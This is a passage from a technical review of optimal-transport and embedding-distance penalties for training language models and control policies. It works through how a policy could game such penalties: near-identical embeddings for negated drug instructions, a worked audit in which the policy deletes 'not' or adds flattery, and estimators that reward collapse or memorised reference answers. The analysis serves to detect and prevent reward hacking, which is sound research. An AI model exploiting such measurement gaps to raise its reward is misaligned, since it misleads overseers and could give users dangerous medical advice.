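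Single examples from other papers look much the same. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original with SONAR embeddings, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), the negation of a reference answer was closer to it than every other sentence compared except the language model's own conclusion. The usual explanation, which *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) repeats, is that embedding models learn a word's meaning from the words around it, and opposites appear in the same contexts.

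Frias examined a safety check from a working agent system that was supposed to raise an alarm when the cosine similarity between a rewritten instruction and the original fell below 0.60. Across two small collections, the check caught none of the 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, all of which scored 0.83 or higher. One rewrite replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness and scored 0.961. A cosine-distance penalty with $\beta=5$ would subtract only 0.195 for that change, so a proxy gain of 0.2 would outweigh it.

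For each kind of edit, Frias reports how often a meaning-breaking rewrite lay further from the original than a faithful one, where 50% is chance. For negation, the rates were 43% and 44% in the two collections. They were lower for changed quantities (16% and 7%) and for weakened obligations, such as "must" to "should" (0% and 13%). Cosine distance is symmetric, so strengthening "should" to "must" gives exactly the same distance as weakening it. This suggests, though Frias did not test it, that replacing a hedged claim with a confident one produces just as small a distance.

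*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) examines numbers more closely, using 1,000 test items. Each item pairs a question, such as who owns over 15% of a company, with two answers that differ only in the figure, for example 20% and 5%. A model passes if it places the correct answer closer to the question. Across 13 embedding models and 18 number formats, average accuracy was 54%, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was 50.0% on four-digit integers and highest on numbers such as 0.8, where NV-Embed-v2 reached 74%. The test shows that these embeddings carry little usable information about which number is larger. It does not measure the distance between two doses, and Frias's few examples are more direct evidence on that.

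There is a real counterargument in Frias's own data. A natural reversal shares most of its words with the original and a natural restatement shares few, so comparing them mixes up meaning and wording. Frias therefore also built pairs with equal overlap. The two strongest encoders then told reversals from paraphrases 79% to 90% of the time, and in 29 of 36 comparisons the reversal moved the embedding further than the restatement did. So embeddings do contain the distinction. (The collections are small, with ten pairs per cell and one annotator.)

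For a training penalty, the unmatched comparison is the relevant one, because the policy can make the smallest edit that earns the reward, whether or not a paraphrase would change the same number of words. In that comparison, the restatement moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as the reversal in all 180 cases.

A metric can also make the opposite error and fail to penalise nonsense. *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) replaced words with either synonyms or random words. In one sentence, the synonym edit produced "right relations" and the random edit produced "than relations". Distances between averaged embeddings were almost the same for both kinds of edit. The paper's own measure, based on how fast embeddings change, distinguished the two.

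### Length, and what an optimiser could do with it

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and computed the average cosine similarity between different comments at each length. With DeBERTa, which was never trained for sentence similarity, the average rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. With BGE, which was trained for it, the average rose from 0.452 to 0.612. With a third model, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

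As comments got longer, the average distance between unrelated ones fell by two thirds under DeBERTa and by 29% under BGE. A policy that learned to write longer answers would therefore face a weaker penalty at the same $\beta$ for the same kind of change in content. Because the comments were unrelated, these distances don't directly show how large the penalty for padding an answer would be. Subtracting the average embedding, a common fix, created a new dependence on length under DeBERTa, with high similarity for very short and very long texts and low similarity in between.

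*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. Across 4,410 texts, it found no single embedding dimension that correlated with length strongly enough to shift the cosine much. But many weak correlations can add up along one direction, and under DeBERTa a single direction accounts for 99.9% of Liu and Shu's similarity measure. The flat result for mpnet suggests that both findings may hold for the encoders they tested. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) adds a reason for the variation. In three encoders, embeddings of longer texts crowded together mainly when the text mixed different subjects, and much less when it repeated itself. Off-topic padding would then shrink distances more than repetitive padding.

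Small edits are also harder to detect in longer text. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026), negating or scrambling full-length web text and questionnaire items had much less effect than doing so in short sentences. The averaging formula predicts this, since changing one of $n$ tokens moves the vector by at most about $1/n$ of the distance between the old and new tokens. A policy could therefore reduce the penalty for a false claim by writing a longer answer around it.

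None of these studies searched for texts that an encoder would misplace. They used hand-written edits, simple programs or truncation, so their figures are a lower bound on what an optimiser could find. Training against a sentence-embedding penalty does search for such texts, because the gradient favours outputs with a high proxy reward and a short distance. The DeBERTa set-up in Liu and Shu has a weakness that can be exploited without a search. It reads at most 256 tokens, so two answers that agree up to that point have identical embeddings, and nothing the policy writes afterwards changes the penalty at any $\beta$.

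### An audit with one answer

A small calculation can show which exploits a metric leaves cheap before any training starts. Take this reference answer about a painkiller:

"Take 500 mg every six hours. It may ease the pain. It is not safe with alcohol."

The first harmless variant reorders the opening ("Every six hours, take 500 mg"), and the second rewrites the whole text ("A 500 mg dose four times a day might bring relief, but avoid drinking while on it"). The first exploit deletes "not", the second contains a promise that the drug "will cure" the pain, and the third puts twelve words of flattery in front ("What a thoughtful question! You are clearly taking wonderful care of yourself.").

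The word-edit distances below are real counts, divided by the 17 words of the reference answer. The proxy gains and the "task metric" distances are invented. The task metric represents a metric trained to separate medically different answers and ignore tone.

| Variant | Proxy gain | Edit distance | Gain per distance | Task metric | Gain per distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
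| Rewritten | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 3 |
| "Not" deleted | 0.30 | 0.06 | 5.1 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| "Will cure" | 0.40 | 0.12 | 3.4 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| Flattery | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 10 |

With $\beta=2$ and edit distance as the ground metric, deleting "not" has a net gain of 0.18, promising a cure has 0.16, and flattery has no net gain. The policy therefore puts all its probability on the answer with "not" deleted, which declares the drug safe with alcohol. Under the task metric, flattery has a net gain of 0.40, the false promise has 0.10, and deleting "not" has a net loss of 1.5. The policy then produces flattery, which is probably less dangerous but is still an exploit.

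Raising $\beta$ fixes neither metric. Blocking every exploit takes a $\beta$ above 5.1 under edit distance and above 10 under the task metric, and at those values the penalty also outweighs the gain from the rewritten answer. If the task metric placed flattery at a distance of 0.5 instead of 0.05, flattery's gain per distance would drop to 1, and a $\beta$ of 2.8 would allow only the rewrite. The margin would be thin, because the false promise has a gain per distance of 2.7.

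A real audit would take the proxy gains from the reward model and the distances from the metric. It would need far more variants than this, and it could still rank only the exploits that somebody has thought of. It should concentrate on short edits that reverse part of the text's meaning, since these have high ratios of gain to distance under most text metrics.

### Whether a rough metric is better than none

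The case for using whatever geometry is available is that ignoring distance is also a choice of metric. Total variation treats every pair of different outputs as equally far apart, which is obviously wrong for language. Embedding distances at least track meaning on ordinary text, and in Cao's tests the models' similarity scores correlated at about 0.87 with human ratings. Exact calibration may not matter much for training, since Na and colleagues' results changed only slightly when they replaced a Euclidean cost with a cosine one.

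This doesn't carry over to exploits, because a high correlation over ordinary pairs is weak evidence about the few pairs that optimisation will favour. In the audit, if all distances equal 1, the gain per distance is the proxy gain, and deleting "not" has twice the ratio of the faithful rewrite. Under edit distance it has about 30 times the ratio, so edit distance is much worse than equal distances for that exploit.

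A metric is thus a second proxy, standing in for "differs in a way that matters", and training optimizes against it as it does against the reward model. If deleting the word "not" changes neither the reward model's score nor the distance under the metric, the deletion adds no penalty, but training doesn't favor it either. The dangerous exploits are changes that raise the score but add little or no distance. One way to rule these out is to measure distance in the reward model's own final embedding. If the score is a function of that embedding with Lipschitz constant $K$, the gain per unit of distance can't exceed $K$, so no change can raise the score without adding distance. As with the bisimulation metric, though, the bound applies to good and bad changes alike, and changes that affect neither the score nor the distance can still arise by accident.

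Learned task metrics are meant to add the missing distinctions. Cao's method leaves the embedding model unchanged and gives more weight to the dimensions in which paraphrases are closer than negations. Training the weights on 1,000 examples from the SemAntoNeg benchmark raised the eight models' average accuracy on it from 59% to 75%. Weights learned from simple negations alone raised it by only about 2 points, so the method worked best on the kind of example used to train it.

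Frias found a more severe version of this problem. A model trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another scored 0.83 at separating faithful from unfaithful rewrites on one collection, but 0.53 on a collection from a separate authoring session (chance is 0.5). A rule that combined cosine with word overlap fell from 0.75 to 0.53. Teaching an embedding model to reject near-misses, such as swapped roles or a moved negation, may also make it work less well on ordinary text, since *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports that such training makes it generalise less well in retrieval.

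### Frozen and updated metrics

Na and colleagues fix their token distances before training. Because the metric doesn't change, $\beta$ keeps the same meaning throughout the run, an audit done at the start stays valid for the pairs it covered, and the Lipschitz constant in the guarantee refers to one fixed distance. But the metric's flaws don't change either, so once the policy has found an exploit that is lightly penalized under the metric, it will remain so for the rest of the run.

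Updating the metric could close such holes, depending on how it is updated. If the distances came from the embeddings of the model being trained, the optimiser could lower the penalty by moving those embeddings closer together without changing what the model writes. Blocking the gradient through the metric removes the direct incentive to do this, but the distances would still drift as the model changes. The test functions that Pacchiano and colleagues keep retraining do not change the metric, because they estimate the transport distance for a fixed ground cost.

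A more careful scheme would freeze the metric during each round of training. Between rounds, people would collect the exploits the policy found, label them as far from the reference answers, and retrain the metric. Each new metric needs its own choice of $\beta$ and its own audit, because moving one exploit further from the reference answers also moves harmless answers that resemble it. Frias's failed repairs are a reason to run the audit on text from the current policy, whose style may by then differ from anything in the metric's training data.

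## Estimating transport distances between language-model outputs

A language model gives the exact probability of every possible next token, so a program with a ground metric can directly compute the transport distance between two policies' next-token distributions. The distance between their distributions over whole answers has to be estimated from samples, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{2500}$ different answers of 500 tokens.

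### Next tokens and whole answers

Na and colleagues add up the next-token distances along an answer sampled from the trained policy. Apart from smoothing and truncation, each distance is exact, and averaging the sums over sampled answers gives an unbiased estimate of the expected sum. However, this expected sum is not the distance between whole answers.

Suppose each answer has two tokens, each "a" or "b", and the ground distance between two answers is the number of positions where they differ. The reference policy outputs "aa" 90% of the time and "bb" 10% of the time. Policy C outputs "aa" 10% of the time and "bb" 90% of the time, and policy D always outputs "ba".

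| Policy | Distance at first token | Distance at second token | Sum | $W_1$ between whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| D | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 |

Once policy C has chosen its first token, it continues exactly as the reference would, so the second position adds nothing. Yet 0.8 of the probability has moved from "aa" to "bb", a distance of 2. Policy D differs from the reference at both positions, because the reference always follows "b" with another "b". But "ba" is only one token away from either reference answer, so $W_1$ is 1. The token sum ranks C as the closer policy and the whole-answer distance ranks D as closer, so neither quantity bounds the other. (The KL divergence for policy C is 1.76 by either calculation.)

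The gap between the token sum and the whole-answer distance grows with the length of the answer. If the first token determines the next 499 in the same way, policy C's token sum is still 0.8, but its whole-answer distance is 400. A policy can exploit this wherever one early token leads the reference model itself to produce flattery or a false claim.

### How slowly samples converge

To compare whole answers, a program can draw $n$ answers from each policy, turn each answer into a vector of $d$ numbers with an embedding model, and compute $W_1$ between the two samples. Because the samples are the same size, some optimal transport plan pairs the answers one to one, so the estimate is the lowest average distance between paired vectors over all possible pairings.

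Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, showed that the average $W_1$ distance between a distribution and a sample of $n$ points from it shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$, and no faster, if the distribution has a density and lies in a bounded region of $d > 2$ dimensions. Halving the error therefore takes $2^d$ times as many samples, or 1,024 times as many in 10 dimensions. Choosing the points in some other way doesn't improve this rate, since the lower bound holds for every distribution on at most $n$ points. For MMD, the error shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

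The estimation error depends on the embeddings' intrinsic dimension. If embeddings with hundreds of coordinates lie near a ten-dimensional surface, the error shrinks with sample size $n$ as it would in ten dimensions, until $n$ is large enough to resolve the embeddings' spread around the surface. For distances between two different distributions, only the lower of the two intrinsic dimensions matters under suitable conditions, as Stromme (2023) notes in *Minimum intrinsic dimension scaling for entropic optimal transport*. Stromme also reports that other estimators can do essentially no better in the worst case.

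A language model's answers have no density, because there are finitely many texts of a given maximum length. For a distribution on finitely many points, $W_1$ error eventually shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, but with so many possible texts, this may require far more samples than is practical. The rate can apply much sooner if the answers to a prompt fall into a few tight groups. Weed and Bach prove that if a distribution lies in $m$ balls of radius $\Delta$, inside a space of diameter 1, the average $W_1$ error is at most $12\sqrt{m/n}$ for all $n$ up to $m/(4\Delta^2)$. With five groups of radius 0.02, this bound holds up to about 3,000 samples. However, it only drops below 1, the largest possible distance, once $n$ exceeds $144m$, or 720 answers to this one prompt.

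### The bias from eight answers

The estimated distance between two samples from the same policy is positive on average, because the samples usually differ and a distance cannot be negative. Suppose a policy answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the ground distance between the two answers is 1. With two samples of eight answers each, the estimated $W_1$ averages 0.196, although the true distance is zero. With 100 equally likely answers, all at distance 1 from one another, the average estimate for the same sample size is about 0.93.

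The same upward bias applies when the two policies differ. In its dual form, $W_1$ is a maximum over test functions, and the maximum computed from samples is on average at least as large as the true one. Averaging over a batch of 512 prompts removes much of the noise in the estimates but not this bias.

The bias in the estimated distance depends on how varied the policy's answers are. This matters because training responds to differences between policies, so only a constant bias would be harmless. Suppose the reference policy's answers, once embedded, follow a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions. Two independent answers are then about 14 apart, and each is about 10 from the centre. If the trained policy still equals the reference, the best pairing of eight answers from each policy has an average distance of about 13. If the trained policy has collapsed onto a single answer at the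 centre, the average is about 10. The collapse therefore raises the true distance from 0 to about 10 but lowers the estimate from about 13 to about 10. A penalty based on this estimate would push the policy toward giving the same answer every time.

### The Sinkhorn algorithm

Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, proposed adding an entropy term to the transport problem so that a simple algorithm could solve it. In the version most common in statistics, the smoothed cost is

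$$W_\varepsilon(\pi,\pi_0)=\min_\gamma\;\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,d_{ij}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma\,\|\,\pi_0\otimes\pi),$$

where $\pi_0\otimes\pi$ is the plan that sends every reference outcome to the new outcomes in the same proportions, and $\varepsilon$ sets the amount of smoothing. The optimal plan always has the form $\gamma_{ij}=u_iK_{ij}v_j$, which leaves only one factor per row and one per column to find:

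1. For every pair of outcomes, compute $K_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}/\varepsilon}$, which is near 1 for short moves and near 0 for long ones.
2. Set every column factor $v_j$ to 1.
3. Set each row factor to $u_i=\pi_0(i)/\sum_jK_{ij}v_j$. The rows of the table now add up to the reference probabilities.
4. Set each column factor to $v_j=\pi(j)/\sum_iK_{ij}u_i$. The columns now add up to the new policy's probabilities, but the row sums have changed.
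5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the row sums are right to within a chosen tolerance.
6. Compute the cost of the resulting plan, or the dual values $\varepsilon\log v_j$, which act as a price on each outcome of the new policy.

Take two tokens at distance 1, a reference policy of (0.5, 0.5) and a new policy of (0.8, 0.2). The exact $W_1$ is 0.3. With $\varepsilon=0.434$, the entries of $K$ are 1 on the diagonal and 0.1 off it. The row step and then the column step give

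$$\begin{pmatrix}0.455&0.045\\0.045&0.455\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0.727&0.018\\0.073&0.182\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of the second table add up to the required 0.8 and 0.2, but the rows add up to 0.745 and 0.255 instead of 0.5 each. The off-diagonal entries give a transport cost of 0.09, far below the true distance, because this plan starts from the wrong reference policy. The next three iterations give 0.19, 0.27 and 0.30, and the limit is 0.306. Stopping too early can make a policy look much closer to the reference than it is, which fits the sharp drop in performance that Na and colleagues saw when they halved the number of iterations.

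The limit is slightly above 0.3 because of the smoothing. Halving $\varepsilon$ lowers the limit to 0.3001 but slows convergence. The transport cost is only 0.01 after one iteration and 0.19 after four. With very heavy smoothing, the plan no longer depends on distance, and every policy in this example, including the reference itself, has a transport cost of 0.5.

During training, Na and colleagues subtract the dual values from the reward, token by token. At convergence in the example, the first token's dual value is 1.19 higher than the second's, which discourages the token that the policy has made more likely. The final formula in their paper has a minus sign, the opposite of what their dual problem implies, and that sign would reward moving away from the reference. The penalties they measured during training rise with the KL penalty (correlation 0.917), so the error is probably only in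 the printed formula.

Small values of $\varepsilon$ also cause numerical failures. In 32-bit arithmetic, $e^{-z}$ becomes exactly zero once $z$ exceeds about 103. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this happens for any distance above roughly 1.03. Next-token distributions share a vocabulary, so each token at least has distance zero to itself. Two samples of whole answers may have no text in common, in which case a row of $K$ can consist entirely of zeros and step 3 divides by zero. The standard repair, according to Zhu and colleagues, is to work with logarithms. With $f_i=\varepsilon\log u_i$ and $g_j=\varepsilon\log v_j$, the row step becomes

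$$f_i=\varepsilon\log\pi_0(i)-\varepsilon\log\sum_j e^{(g_j-d_{ij})/\varepsilon},$$

and the program subtracts the largest exponent before it exponentiates. This prevents the division by zero but doesn't speed up convergence. They advise choosing $\varepsilon$ on the same scale as typical ground distances.

The algorithm's speed matters for tokens but hardly matters for small samples of answers. With $n$ tokens or answers per policy, an exact solver takes on the order of $n^3\log n$ operations, while each Sinkhorn iteration takes $n^2$. For a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the table of distances has ten billion entries, so Na and colleagues truncate it. For eight answers from each policy, the table has 64 entries, and an exact pairing takes far less time than generating the answers.

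### How smoothing changes the sampling error

Smoothing also reduces the number of samples needed, if the goal is to estimate the smoothed cost. Genevay, Chizat and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences*, proved that for bounded regions and smooth ground costs the average error is at most of order

$$\frac{e^{\kappa/\varepsilon}}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\varepsilon^{-\lfloor d/2\rfloor}\Big),$$

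where $\kappa$ depends on the range and slope of the cost. The rate in $n$ is the same as for MMD, and the dimension now appears in the constant. Mena and Weed (2019), in *Statistical bounds for entropic optimal transport*, removed the exponential factor for squared Euclidean costs. Stromme then showed that the error depends on how many balls of radius about $\varepsilon$ it takes to cover the simpler of the two distributions, so that structure finer than $\varepsilon$ no longer matters.

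*Finite-sample bounds for regularized optimal transport* (González-Sanz, Nutz and Stromme, 2026) gives the newest bounds. For Lipschitz costs on bounded sets, the bias from sampling is at most of order $\varepsilon^{-\alpha/2}/\sqrt n$, where $\alpha$ is any number above the smaller of the two distributions' intrinsic dimensions. The variance is at most $4M^2/n$ regardless of the smoothing or dimension, where $M$ is the largest cost. Bias is therefore again the larger concern.

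Increasing $\varepsilon$ reduces the sampling error but can widen the gap between the smoothed and true transport costs. Genevay and colleagues also bound this gap. In a ten-dimensional region of diameter 1, with a ground cost of slope at most 1, their bound is 1.09 at $\varepsilon=0.01$, which exceeds the largest possible transport cost. At $\varepsilon=0.001$ it falls to 0.16, but the factor $\varepsilon^{-5}$ in the sampling bound rises to $10^{15}$. Actual errors may be much smaller than these upper bounds, but the theory gives no reason to think that eight answers are enough.

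For estimating the unsmoothed distance, González-Sanz and colleagues find that the best choice of $\varepsilon$ for each $n$ gives an error of about $n^{-1/(\alpha+2)}$, ignoring logarithms. In ten dimensions, halving the error then takes about 4,000 times as many samples. For squared Euclidean costs, replacing the entropy term with a squared penalty on the plan reduces this to 128 times as many, compared with a theoretical optimum of 32 times.

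Genevay and colleagues also simulated drawing two samples from one distribution and computed a corrected version of the smoothed cost, whose true value is zero. They averaged 300 runs per setting. For uniform distributions on a cube, the estimate shrank at similar rates in all dimensions when $\varepsilon$ was 1 or more, and increasing $\varepsilon$ further brought little gain. When $\varepsilon$ was smaller, the estimate shrank more slowly in higher dimensions. The runs varied least when $\varepsilon$ was small and the dimension high, so the estimates there were consistently wrong rather than noisy. These simulations used only synthetic data, and a limited literature search up to October 2026 found no comparable test on language-model answers.

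### Debiased Sinkhorn divergence

The correction in those simulations addresses another defect, the nonzero smoothed cost between a distribution and itself. Suppose the reference policy gives three answers with equal probability, at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. Under very heavy smoothing, the reference has a cost of 0.89 against itself, while a policy that always gives the middle answer has a cost of only 0.67. The penalty would therefore favour collapse onto the middle answer, even with unlimited samples. Versions with a plain entropy term, like Na and colleagues', instead favour spreading probability out.

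The debiased Sinkhorn divergence subtracts the two self-costs:

$$S_\varepsilon(\pi,\pi_0)=W_\varepsilon(\pi,\pi_0)-\tfrac12W_\varepsilon(\pi,\pi)-\tfrac12W_\varepsilon(\pi_0,\pi_0).$$

In the example, this gives 0 for the reference and 0.22 for the collapsed policy. Zhu and colleagues explain that without the correction, the penalty keeps pushing after the two distributions match. The divergence is not a metric. It approaches the ordinary transport cost as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, and a squared MMD whose kernel is minus half the ground cost as $\varepsilon$ grows.

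Debiasing removes the error due to smoothing but leaves most of the error due to sampling. The usual estimate of a policy's self-cost compares its set of eight answers with itself. Each answer can be matched to itself at distance zero, so with little smoothing the correction is close to zero.

### Comparing the estimators

The example with 100-dimensional normal embeddings shows how much the choice of estimator matters with eight answers from each policy. The table gives averages, which are comparable only within a row because each row has its own scale.

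| Estimator | Policy equal to the reference | Policy collapsed onto the centre |
|---|---|---|
| True $W_1$ | 0 | 10.0 |
| Exact pairing | about 13 | 10.0 |
| Debiased Sinkhorn, almost no smoothing | about 13 | 10.0 |
| Debiased Sinkhorn, very heavy smoothing | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Squared MMD without self-pairs | 0 | 2.9 |
| Sliced $W_1$ | 0.56 | 0.80 |

Exact pairing and debiased Sinkhorn with little smoothing both get the order wrong. MMD gets it right because it subtracts the distances within each sample. Its squared estimate is unbiased if it leaves out the comparison of each answer with itself. A single draw can then give a negative estimate, which is normal when the true value is near zero.

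MMD's drawback is that it reflects distance less faithfully. If a whole distribution shifts by some length, its Wasserstein distance from the original is exactly that length. *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* (2018) shows that MMD does not reproduce the ground distance this way, and that its gradients can vanish near the edges of a distribution, where a policy's unusual answers often lie. The Lipschitz guarantee also doesn't apply to MMD. An MMD penalty bounds the rise in reward error only if the error belongs to the kernel's function class, which for most kernels in use is a stricter condition than being Lipschitz.

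Sliced Wasserstein distances project the embeddings onto random directions and average the one-dimensional distances along them. In one dimension, sorting both samples gives the best pairing. Each projection avoids the curse of dimensionality but loses most of the signal. In 100 dimensions, a shift of length 1 has an average projected length of 0.08, well below the 0.56 that sampling error alone produces.

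A critic network represents the test function in the dual form of $W_1$. It learns to score the trained policy's answers higher than the reference's, and the gap between the average scores is the estimate of the distance. One critic can learn from all prompts and training steps together, so it isn't limited to the eight answers at hand. But the estimate is valid only if the critic is 1-Lipschitz. A critic with slope 3 can give an estimate three times the true distance, and a common remedy, penalising steep slopes at sampled points, doesn't constrain the slopes elsewhere. An undertrained critic gives an estimate that is too low. The policy also changes while the critic is learning, and the two may not converge. Na and colleagues tried a critic in preliminary experiments and found that it regularised the policy too weakly, though they give no figures. Critics have a longer record in control,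 which the section on offline reinforcement learning covers.

| Estimator | Bias with few answers | Variance | Computation | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pairing | Upward, shrinking as $n^{-1/d}$ | Of order $1/n$ | $n^3\log n$ | An answer's partner can switch abruptly |
| Debiased Sinkhorn | Large if $\varepsilon$ is small, close to MMD if large | Of order $1/n$ | $n^2$ per iteration | Smoother as $\varepsilon$ grows |
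| MMD | None without self-pairs | Low, but estimates can be negative | $n^2$ | Smooth, possibly weak for distant answers |
| Sliced $W_1$ | Upward, shrinking as $n^{-1/2}$ | Extra noise from random directions | $L(dn+n\log n)$ for $L$ directions | Weak in high dimensions |
| Critic | Either direction | Depends on its training | Many network updates | Available for every answer, but keeps changing |

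For whole answers sampled in groups of eight, the safest default is unbiased MMD, or debiased Sinkhorn with enough smoothing to behave like MMD. Next-token distributions don't need to be estimated from samples, so Sinkhorn works well for them as long as it converges.

### Training against the estimate

Errors that would be harmless in a single measurement of the distance between two given distributions can accumulate in one direction during training, because the policy changes in whatever way lowers the estimate. The collapse described above is an example. Subtracting the average estimate between two reference samples would make the reported numbers look better but would not prevent the collapse, because subtracting a constant leaves the gradient unchanged.

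Reusing reference answers creates another way to exploit the penalty. Because the reference policy never changes, a training run could store eight of its answers per prompt and compare every later policy with them. In the earlier example, the reference policy has 100 equally likely answers at distance 1 from one another. Suppose the eight stored answers are all different.

| Policy | Average estimate | True $W_1$ |
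|---|---|---|
| The reference itself | 0.92 | 0 |
| Equal probability on the eight stored answers | 0.34 | 0.92 |

When the distance is estimated from eight stored reference answers per prompt, a policy that copies those answers gets a much smaller estimated distance than the reference model itself does. If one of the eight is an exploit, the policy can raise its probability from 1% to 12.5% while the penalty falls. Drawing fresh reference answers at every step removes the incentive to memorise, but it requires running the reference model more often. Storing thousands of answers per prompt also works if they cover most of the reference model's likely outputs.

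When a critic estimates the distance, the policy can move to answers that the critic wrongly scores as typical of the reference. Retraining the critic on those answers corrects the mistake, but the policy may already have received a high proxy reward for them, and it can then move to other answers that the critic misjudges.

An independent check would catch many of these failures. At intervals during training, a developer could draw several hundred new answers from both policies for a few prompts and compute two estimates of the distance that are not used in the penalty. The first is the exact pairing distance, which is on average too high. The second is the gap between the policies on a 1-Lipschitz test function, fitted on half of the answers and evaluated on the other half, which is on average too low. If the training estimate falls while the lower of the two rises, the policy is probably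 exploiting the estimator. In high dimensions the two estimates may be too far apart to show whether this is happening, and any flaw in the embedding used to measure distances affects both.

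## Control experiments: Wasserstein trust regions

A Wasserstein trust region limits how far each update can move the policy, because value estimates from the previous policy's data become unreliable after a large change. Collecting fresh data after each update corrects outdated estimates but not a flawed reward, because the new data contain the same reward errors.

### Drift over many updates

Let $\delta$ be the largest $W_1$ distance that one update may cover. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the reference policy after $K$ updates satisfies

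$$W_1(\pi_K,\pi_0)\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}W_1(\pi_k,\pi_{k-1})\;\le\;K\delta.$$

A fixed-reference penalty penalizes the policy's total distance from the reference, whereas a trust region limits only how far the policy moves in each update. If the reward error is $L$-Lipschitz and each update moves the policy by at most $\delta$, the mean error can therefore rise by up to $LK\delta$ after $K$ updates, a bound that grows as training continues.

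Terpin and colleagues give an example in which the drift reaches this maximum. An agent can go left for a reward of $-1$ or right for $+1$, and it starts by always going left. The ground cost between the two actions is 1. Each update moves a probability of $\varepsilon$ to the right, so the agent always goes right after $1/\varepsilon$ updates, or 100 updates when $\varepsilon=0.01$. If the higher reward for going right were a proxy error, the policy would still reach the exploit, and a smaller radius would only delay it.

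In tasks with many states, the limit usually applies to the average distance over the states the current policy visits, which can allow even more drift. Suppose the current policy spends 1% of its time in some state. With a limit of 0.01, one update can replace the action there with another at distance 1. If the reference policy spent half its time in that state, this update can add 0.5 to the average distance over the states the reference policy visits.

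A penalty on the distance from the previous policy can stop the drift, but only under narrow conditions. In a one-step problem with a $W_1$ penalty and a constant $\beta$, each update moves the probability at $y$ to the output $y'$ that maximises $r(y')-\beta\,d(y,y')$. The next update would move it on to $y''$ only if the gain $r(y'')-r(y')$ exceeded $\beta\,d(y',y'')$, but then, by the triangle inequality, $y''$ would already have been the better destination from $y$. The policy therefore moves once and stays where a fixed-reference penalty would have put it. This argument fails for a squared distance. If the reward rises with constant slope $g$, a policy under a squared penalty keeps shifting by $g/(2\beta)$ at every update. Drift can also resume if $\beta$ shrinks during training.

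Training can limit both the size of each policy update and the policy's divergence from a reference policy. RLHF often does this by combining PPO, which limits each update, with a separate KL penalty on divergence from the reference.

### OT-TRPO

Terpin and colleagues' algorithm, OT-TRPO, adapts trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard method that limits the KL divergence of each update. At each update, it looks for the policy $\pi'$ that solves

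$$\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_\pi}\big[C(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi'(\cdot\mid s))\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy, $\mu_\pi$ is the distribution of states it visits, $A$ is the advantage, and $C$ is the optimal-transport cost between the two action distributions. The objective does not account for the different states the new policy will visit, so it is a reasonable approximation only for small policy changes.

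Checking the constraint directly would require solving a transport problem in every state. Terpin and colleagues prove that a search over a single number gives the same optimal value:

$$\min_{\beta\ge0}\;\Big\{\beta\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_\pi,\,a\sim\pi}\Big[\max_{a'}\big(A(s,a')-\beta\,c(a,a')\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The multiplier $\beta$ is the penalty per unit of transport, and $c$ is the ground cost. The expression is convex in $\beta$, so an ordinary one-dimensional solver can minimise it. The result holds for continuous actions if the state and action spaces are compact and the advantage and cost are continuous.

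In the left–right example, the initial advantages are 0 for left and 2 for right. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the dual problem is to minimise $0.01\beta+\max(0,\,2-\beta)$. The minimum is 0.02, at $\beta=2$, and it equals the gain from moving 1% of the probability to an action that is better by 2. At this $\beta$, staying and moving are equally good, so the maximisation alone doesn't determine how much probability should move. OT-TRPO splits the probability and moves exactly 1% of it, which is the most that $\varepsilon$ allows. Without splitting, the update would have to move either all of the probability, which exceeds the limit, or none of it.

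The practical algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate the advantages of its actions.
2. Find $\beta$ with the one-dimensional solver.
3. Update the policy. For finite states and actions, the exact solution gives the new probabilities. For continuous actions, the policy is a normal distribution with a fixed spread, and gradient ascent adjusts its mean $m(s)$ to increase $\sum_s\max\big(A(s,a')-\beta\,c(m(s),a'),\,0\big)$, where $a'$ is the action taken in state $s$.

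When the cost is a squared distance, an action pulls the mean toward itself only if its advantage exceeds its transport cost. Terpin and colleagues acknowledge that this gradient step doesn't split probability and can break the limit if it runs to convergence.

The radii used for continuous tasks are also loose. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the limit on the average squared distance is 0.4, which allows a shift of 0.63 per update. Each of the three torques ranges from $-1$ to 1, so six updates could cross the whole action range. In the continuous version of MountainCar, the limit is 8.99, but the squared distance between two permitted actions is at most 4, so the limit, taken literally, excludes no policy that stays within the permitted range.

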